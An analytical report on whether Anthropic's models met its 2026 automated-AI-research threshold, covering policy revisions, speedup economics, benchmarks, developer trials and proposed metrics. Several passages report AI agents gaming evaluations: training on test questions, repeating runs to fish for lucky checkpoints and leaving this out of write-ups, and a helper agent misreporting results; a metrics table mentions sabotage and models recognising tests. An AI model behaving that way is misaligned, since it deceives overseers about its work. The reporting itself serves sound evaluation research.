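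The largest change came in February, when Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold. Under version 2.2, a model crossed it if it could do one junior employee's job. Since April, a model that qualifies by replacing researchers must be able to do the jobs of the entire research staff. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule out that level of capability, and it reversed the burden of proof in the same document. The timing looks bad, but there is an innocent explanation. A threshold that depends on subjective judgements is a poor trigger, and Anthropic had already agreed to write the sabotage reports that crossing it would have required.

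Critics of the rewrite also objected more broadly to its move away from "hard commitments". Someone at Anthropic anticipated this objection in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day version 3.0 came out. The post argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

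The earlier versions partly support this. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, in which case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. But both passages are about relaxing precautions because of what others do, not changing what counts as crossing a threshold, and Anthropic did not cite rivals as its reason for rewording this test in April or July.

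If Anthropic changed the threshold in July to avoid meeting it, the change helped little. The new wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date used for the August Risk Report's assessment of the company's models, and METR thought it plausible that those models had met the threshold anyway. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which still had the July wording.

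## How much must AI speed up researchers to double the rate of progress?

To double the rate of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because part of each year's progress comes from larger computers and researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A simple calculation gives a required speedup of about 9x. Plausible changes to a single assumption give answers from about 5x to 39x, and in some economic models no speedup would be enough.

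### From 9-fold to 81-fold

In Anthropic's example, effective compute triples twice in a normal year, once from more compute and once from better algorithms, so it grows 9-fold. In a year of doubled progress, it triples four times, so it grows 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

AI can't do much to increase the supply of chips within a year, so suppose that compute still triples only once. The other three triplings then have to come from algorithms, which would be 27 times as efficient by the end of the year.

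Algorithms that become 27 times as efficient in a year, instead of 3 times, are improving three times as fast, because the same gain would have taken three years at the old pace. This measures progress on a logarithmic scale, where every tripling counts as an equal step.

The factor of three depends on how much of normal progress comes from compute. If none did, algorithms would only have to improve twice as fast to double the rate of progress. The larger compute's share, the faster algorithms would have to improve. With the growth factors that Anthropic estimated in 2024, they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collected other estimates, which put growth in training compute at 4–5× a year and algorithmic progress mostly between 3× and 10× a year. If compute grows 4.5× a year, algorithms would have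 to improve between 2.7 and 3.4 times as fast, so three is a fair round number.

### From faster algorithms to faster researchers

Tripling the hours that researchers work would not triple the pace at which algorithms improve. Researchers think of a change, write the code, and then run an experiment on the company's chips to see whether the change works. If they get faster but use the same chips, they spend more of their time waiting for results.

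Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. One of the simplest is the Cobb–Douglas function:

*S* = *L*ᵃ × *E*¹⁻ᵃ

Here *S* is the speed of algorithmic progress, *L* is research labour and *E* is the compute available for experiments. Each is relative to what the company would have without AI's help, so 1 means no change. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speed depends on labour.

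If labour and experiments matter equally, *a* is one half and the formula becomes *S* = √*L* × √*E*. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.4. To triple the speed with no extra experiments, √*L* must equal 3, so *L* must be 9.

That uplift has to apply to the researchers' whole job, not just their coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests picturing a fourfold uplift as one that would leave a company indifferent between having its AI systems and having technical staff who could magically work four hours in every hour (or nine hours, for a ninefold uplift).

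Nobody has a good measurement of *a*, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Labour's exponent (*a*) | Uplift needed to double the speed of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

The last column applies to Anthropic's example. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, concluded that reaching Anthropic's threshold would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, using exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. But that uplift doubles only the speed of research, not overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and supplies half of normal progress, research has to go three times as fast to double overall progress, which requires an uplift of 7.4 with the same exponents. Someone who used 3.5 would therefore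 expect Anthropic to reach the threshold well before its overall progress had doubled.

Company budgets are one clue to the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that spends efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If *a* were one third, the necessary uplift would be 27. I would give this figure little weight, because the cost of developing a model isn't quite the same as a research budget, and companies publish too little to determine the exponent.

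### As ideas get harder to find

The ninefold uplift would start the faster pace but not sustain it. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Companies normally make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both grow about 3× a year. At those rates, each tripling of efficiency takes about three times as much research as the one before.

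Algorithms improving at triple speed go through three triplings in a year, so research input would have to grow 27-fold to hold that pace. Hiring and chip purchases would still supply only a threefold increase, so AI would have to supply the remaining factor of nine. If AI can add only labour, and research input grows with the square root of labour, the uplift has to grow by a factor of 81 over the year. It would start at 9 and need to reach 27 after three months and 81 after six.

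*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reached a lower figure by similar reasoning. It drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in that investigation, read the estimate as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold and asked what it implied about researchers. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, which initially requires an uplift of 4 to 9. After several months of faster progress, the required uplift might be about 10.

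An uplift of 10 fits the figures from Cunningham and colleagues only near the bottom of Cotra's starting range. If algorithms improve at double speed, the required uplift starts at 4 and reaches 10 after about five months. If they improve at triple speed, it passes 10 within two weeks. This comparison is rough because the figures describe steady growth, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the same relationship to hold during an acceleration. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain and says it could be substantially too high or too low. The estimate is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report, though self-reports are weak evidence.

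Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher being able to think, read, talk and type ten times as fast. She warns against picturing it as ten researchers in place of one, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research that much by hiring any number of people.

### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra's larger worry is that researchers who now do a year's work in little more than a month will build better models, which will speed them up further. If the acceleration compounds this way, Cotra argues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

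Whether the speed-up compounds depends on whether AI increases research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that raising a model's score by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, and that this gain makes further improvements about 15% harder to find. If a model that scores one point higher raises total research effort by more than 15%, it more than offsets the added difficulty, and progress would keep accelerating even without new staff or more chips. If it raises research effort by less, the acceleration fades unless something else sustains it.

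Cunningham and colleagues compared this with changes since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers had reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that report, but even if it was accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. Counting labour as half of research effort would lower that to about 4%.

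This is a reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself over that period, but it is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the 9% is an average and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising. An earlier Forethought analysis was more optimistic about the loop's strength. It estimated that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which would let full automation of the work keep accelerating progress even on a fixed stock of chips.

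A real acceleration could also be temporary, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. For instance, if software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI solves the problems it is good at, then slows to the pace of the rest. A developer in the middle of a spurt might see its progress double and reasonably expect further acceleration. Anthropic's July wording requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so Anthropic would have to distinguish a spurt from the start of a longer acceleration.

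### Waiting for experiments

Many researchers expect a shortage of compute to stop the process much earlier. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. Labour would increase 900-fold, while the compute for training and experiments would grow as usual.

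With equal exponents, algorithms would improve √900 = 30 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 15 times as fast if compute normally supplied half of it. The researchers' estimates ranged from about twice as fast (ten years of progress in four or five) to about 20 times as fast (60 years in three). If a 900-fold increase in labour only doubled the rate of progress, crossing Anthropic's threshold would require an uplift of 900, a hundred times the simple estimate.

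Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already backed up waiting for chips. Small experiments use less compute, but their results can be misleading because some methods work only on large models. For example, training on human feedback might not improve a model as small as GPT-2, even though it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

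These interviews took place in March 2024 with a handful of people from the interviewers' professional networks. Thirty copies of a person would also get less done than one person with thirty times as many hours, so 900 overstates the uplift in Cotra's sense. Still, the interviews are a useful check on the square-root formula, which sets no limit on how much adding labour can speed up progress, although each addition helps less.

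Other models do limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that testing an idea takes a week of work and then a week of waiting for the experiment. Even if AI made the work instantaneous, each idea would still take a week, so research could never go more than twice as fast. Anthropic's example requires research to go three times as fast, so no speedup of the work would be enough.

The difference comes from how well labour can replace compute. Kwa compares inputs that can't replace each other to left and right shoes, and inputs that can to butter and margarine. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function and 0.5 in the example of the two weeks. With labour and compute weighted equally, tripling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 26 at an elasticity of 0.7 and is impossible below about 0.6.

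Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of their model gave diverging results, so the best direct attempt to find out whether there is a ceiling was inconclusive.

Training compute might also limit progress. Multiplying the gains from compute and algorithms, as in 3 × 27 = 81, assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models, at about 2.5× a year compared with 1.5× for small ones. In the extreme case, an algorithm designed for a computer that doesn't exist yet would bring no benefit until someone built it. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large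 models because companies kept building larger ones. If chips became the constraint, researchers might look for different methods.

### Ways around the shortage

The main reply is that faster researchers can also learn more from each experiment. In the two-week example, suppose better planning cuts the wait to half a week without losing any information. An uplift of 6 would then triple the speed of research, which no uplift could do with the original wait. The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested several ways to learn more from each experiment, such as catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and choosing the smallest scale that would answer the question. They also mentioned improvements to prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute. Their estimates of the gains varied widely, ranging from 5% to fivefold for eliminating bugs.

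Spending patterns are also evidence against a low ceiling. If labour and compute were useful only in fixed proportions, the share of companies' budgets spent on compute should have shrunk as chips got cheaper. It doesn't seem to have shrunk, although companies may also buy chips for reasons largely unrelated to research.

Two of the economists who wrote the September paper had already weighed the possible bottlenecks in a July note for METR (2026). They did not find the evidence for any one of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November investigation found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent progress from accelerating more. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check the evidence most directly relevant to this dispute.

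Under the strictest ceiling, research could at most double in speed. If compute supplied half of normal progress, overall progress could then be at most 1.5 times as fast as before. The central estimate in METR's main result is higher, at about 2, but its range of roughly 1.3 to 3 includes 1.5.

A company can also buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has a strong incentive to expand its experiments in proportion. This makes the threshold much easier to reach. With equal exponents, tripling both labour and experiment compute triples the speed of research, so an uplift of 3 has the same effect as an uplift of 9 without the extra compute. But about half of the acceleration is then due to the extra chips, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's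 acceleration falls below 50% on this assumption. Anthropic's test requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy doesn't specify whether a little under half is substantial, or how to divide the credit when a company buys the chips because AI has given its researchers more experiments worth running.

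## What evidence can show that AI is automating research?

No single kind of evidence can settle this yet, and the two routes across Anthropic's threshold require different kinds. To show that models could replace a research staff, testers would have to watch the models do research from start to finish without help. To show a doubling of progress, testers would need evidence of how much people and AI get done together. Most public experiments test models working alone. In those published up to November 2026, the models could do most of the engineering but struggled with the research around it. The best evidence about acceleration is in companies' private records.

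### Tasks that a program can score

Task suites are collections of problems that a program can mark automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the suites that cover AI research. In RE-Bench, for example, AI agents (models that can carry out many steps on their own) and human experts work on the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits.

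PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to improve small language models through further training. In March, Clark (2026) reported in *ImportAI 449* that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The unimproved models averaged 7.5%, and human teams who had trained the same models at their own laboratories reached 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9% in September 2025, so the gap with the human teams was closing fast. Some agents cheated by training their models on the test questions.

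Suites like these are easy to repeat and leave little room for dispute about which models passed, but they cover only work that can be scored. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks involved in research at a leading AI company and rated from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. Most suites cover the tasks on such a list that are closest to software engineering. Chan and colleagues conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but may not show how far away it still is.

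### Time horizons

METR converts scores on its task suite into a length of time. The 50% time horizon, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

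*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which *P* is 0.5), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, *P* is 0.8 when *t* is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in 12 hours. The experts METR timed were new to each project, and someone who already knew the code might have needed much less time. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

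Horizons have still grown quickly. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. After METR updated its suite in November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a horizon of about one working week for the latest models, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

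This trend may be an unreliable way to check whether progress has doubled, because equal multiples in time horizon may not reflect equal improvements in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from 4 to 40 minutes between 2023 and 2024 was within that 2-to-30-minute range. If Fithian is right, time horizons overstate how fast AI improved in those years, and a later acceleration would look smaller by comparison.

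Uncertainty about the human times affects the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Why a saturated suite can't rule the threshold out

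A low score on a set of tasks shows that a model is below a capability threshold only if every model past the threshold would score well. Anthropic used this reasoning in October 2024, when it planned to use software tasks lasting two to eight hours to show that a model had not reached its first threshold for AI research. Once models complete nearly all the tasks, the scores can no longer rule out the threshold, because a model that is good only at such tasks gets the same score as one that could run a laboratory.

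METR's suite was close to that point by early 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) released in January took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

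When a model can complete most of the tasks in a test suite, small decisions by the testers also affect its result more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated suspected cheating.

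Adding longer tasks keeps a test suite useful for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, making the tasks four times as long extends the suite's life by only about seven months. Long tasks are also expensive to time, so testers more often have to guess how long a person would need.

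METR also added tasks that require judgement, which give the models more room to fail. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on graders' opinions, but they can still help rule out full replacement of a research staff.

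### Timing people with and without AI

Task suites measure what models can do alone. The most direct way to measure how much AI helps people is a randomized trial. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers had thought AI was speeding them up.

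METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers the data unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes tenfold speedups from the results, so METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged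 some developers from taking part. Some participants worked on other things while their agents ran, and then could not say how long a task had taken.

Taken at face value, an 18% saving is an uplift of about 1.2, far below the 9 in the simple calculation for doubling AI progress. But the second trial studied open-source programmers using the tools of late 2025, and it probably lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. It is therefore poor evidence against a large uplift at an AI company a year later. As people depend more on AI, it also becomes harder to find anyone willing to work without it in a comparison group.

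### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys avoid that difficulty because respondents don't have to give up the tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. According to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

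Both numbers could be accurate. Suppose someone uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, and that they would never have bothered to make without AI. The work went ten times as fast, but the employer gained only a chart that nobody had needed much. The value gained is the relevant measure for the rate of AI progress.

The main reason to distrust such answers is the 2025 trial, in which developers were wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may instead underestimate AI's benefit as they get used to it, or stop counting a job as theirs once AI has taken it over. Surveys are most useful for comparisons, such as between a company's safety researchers and the teams that train its models. The same doubts apply to Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

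### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests provide a record of real improvements to AI training made by people and by AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

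Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR's analyst, with help from an AI coding tool, graded the originality of every record's idea on a four-level scale from shallow to breakthrough. None of the records crediting an AI agent reached the top two levels. However, one of the agents found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

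The AI contributions appear minor, but most of the human progress also came from modest ideas. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, and deeper ones for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR found that the four AI records looked much like recent human records, though four is too few to show a difference in depth. If research at large companies also advances mainly through modest ideas, AI could speed it up a lot without having any deep ones.

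The records don't show how much effort it took to set them, because failed attempts aren't recorded and nobody disclosed how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them. The winning idea may also have been in an agent's training data. The model trained in the contest has only 124 million parameters, so the gains may not carry over to large models, although Muon, a training method from the contest, has since been used to train large commercial ones.

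In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure based on the cost of such improvements. It also warned that people tend to report AI's successes at problems like these, which makes the results hard to generalize. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the study covered only AI working alone, whereas researchers mostly use it as a tool. METR could only sketch a hypothetical curve for researchers and AI working together.

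### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent something comparable to a recent human discovery, a training technique called SDPO in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test used two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access, and instructions to find a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

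Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye corrected for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

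By the time the results came out, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Epoch could no longer test whether they would have invented the method, so it tested whether they could implement it. GPT-6 Astra did best, apparently by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea.

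The comparison was hard because the SDPO method worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would presumably have found nothing as good. Fable 5's failure may also be weak evidence about Anthropic's internal models, because Kirgis and colleagues report that the company deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. And the test covered only one discovery. The test is fairly strong evidence that these two models could not replace a good research staff in mid-2026, but weak evidence about how much they could help one.

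### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that had no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table's data no longer resembles what a model expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

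Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the study's coauthors had not expected this. Their first ideas also resembled those of the original researchers. But after disappointing early results, the agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon, and settled for weaker ones. One agent stopped exploring after 5 of its planned 42 hours.

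Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started over, although each had more than half of its $3,000 left at the end.

This time the investigators found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to get a better grade. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. Perhaps Epoch's models behaved worse because they were trying to raise a metric, while these agents had to satisfy readers, but two small studies can't establish that.

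The study's obvious weakness is its sample of two papers. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and might have favoured their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they disclosed this. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It failed in much the same ways, except that it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

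Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases but has worse problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Newer models still fell short in later tests. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November, five models all fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges, with 12 hours each and freedom to design their own experiments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that same month that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

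### From set tasks to a team's work

Whoever writes a task for a suite has already made the hardest decisions: whether the problem is worth solving, whether it can be solved, and what would count as a solution. A research team has to make those decisions itself, and a bad one can waste months of good engineering. Even Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question that experts had judged worthwhile, so the study didn't test whether agents could choose a worthwhile question themselves.

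Judging results seems to be a separate skill from producing them. The AI reviewers in that study noticed serious flaws but listed them alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave all the flaws about equal weight. It is also unclear how good the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Errors matter more as projects get longer. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any uncorrected error ruins the project, the agent succeeds only 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, its chance of success rises to 82%. Short tasks can't reveal this difference, because the agent does well on each step either way. One hopeful sign is that the lead agents in the Kirgis study caught all five cases that the investigators found of a helper agent misreporting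 its results.

Coordination has had the least public testing. In a company, many projects compete for the same chips, and somebody has to decide which to stop. People also need to learn what other teams have tried and notice when two results conflict. An agent that directs a few helpers on one question faces only a small part of this work.

A team is also much harder to test than a person. A tester can give one programmer two hundred small tasks and compare the times with and without AI. Testing a 30-person team on a six-month project takes 15 person-years, and a trial with ten teams using AI and ten without would take 300. Even with 57 developers and 800 tasks, METR could not get a precise answer. A company that wants to know about its own staff also has only one research department, and can't run it twice.

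Replacement is easier to rule out than to prove, because reliable failure at one necessary job is enough to show that models can't replace a whole research staff. This makes the open-ended tests valuable even with so few cases. But failing them doesn't rule out acceleration, since an agent that abandons good ideas too early may still be extremely useful to a researcher who tells it to keep going.

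### What companies can see

Companies can track real projects over months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization now logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. The tenth of its researchers who use AI most each use more than $7,000 worth a day at public prices. These figures show that AI does a great deal of work there, but they don't measure how useful that work is, since three days an agent spends on a dead end count as much as three days that lead to a finding.

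Counts of output have a similar flaw. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July note for METR, Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents give individual researchers an uplift of more than 2. The gap between these figures is a good reason not to use the amount of code as a measure of research.

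Company data can also contradict benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons from real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated these ratios, and the companies may not define a task or a success as METR does. Some gap is still plausible, because real work is messier than a test and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

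### Fourteen metrics for research automation

Chan and colleagues proposed a more systematic set of records in March 2026. They rated how easy each would be to collect and how reluctant companies might be to share it.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Real research is messier |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results vary with the tasks and people chosen |
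| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches AI sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Models act on instructions, so their own inclinations stay unknown |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Models may recognize a test |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Many causes besides AI |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Subjective answers |
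| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time is not output |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Reviewers miss some defects |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | AI may evade detection |
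| 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring has other causes |
| 12. How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand also changes the split |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

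Developers could now publish compute's share of research spending, the number of researchers on each team, and estimates of efficiency gains, and several already publish some of these. Companies already track compute and salaries, so calculating compute's share would take little more than accounting. They also know how many researchers each team has, and outsiders can partly reconstruct those counts from public profiles. Estimates of efficiency gains could start from existing training runs, even if the estimates were incomplete.

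The easiest metrics to publish are among the weakest evidence of acceleration. Data on how a company divides its compute would be stronger evidence. If a company uses a growing share of its chips to run its own research agents, and that use grows faster than use by customers, automation is a likely reason. But publishing these figures would help competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics only with auditors or a few government officials.

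The metrics are more informative together. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, and a year later its compute spending has doubled while the rest is unchanged. Compute's share has risen from 75% to 86%. This could mean that agents are doing work the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or that it trained a bigger model. Data on how the company used its chips would help distinguish the two. Headcount alone could mislead, because people may become more valuable while they still do the few jobs that AI can't, and a company might hire more of them until shortly before full automation.

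The metrics would give the least warning when AI automates the last research job that only people can do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. Automating that last job might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

None of the fourteen directly measures the counterfactual baseline in Anthropic's test. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

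## Did Anthropic's models cross the threshold in 2026?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, but it based that decision on what it expected from later models. People still dispute whether its pace of progress had already doubled. METR estimated that month that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The threshold could also be crossed by replacing the research staff, but there was little dispute that the models had not reached that point. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not seem close to doing so.

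### Sixteen employees in February

In February, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't easily replace a junior researcher was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

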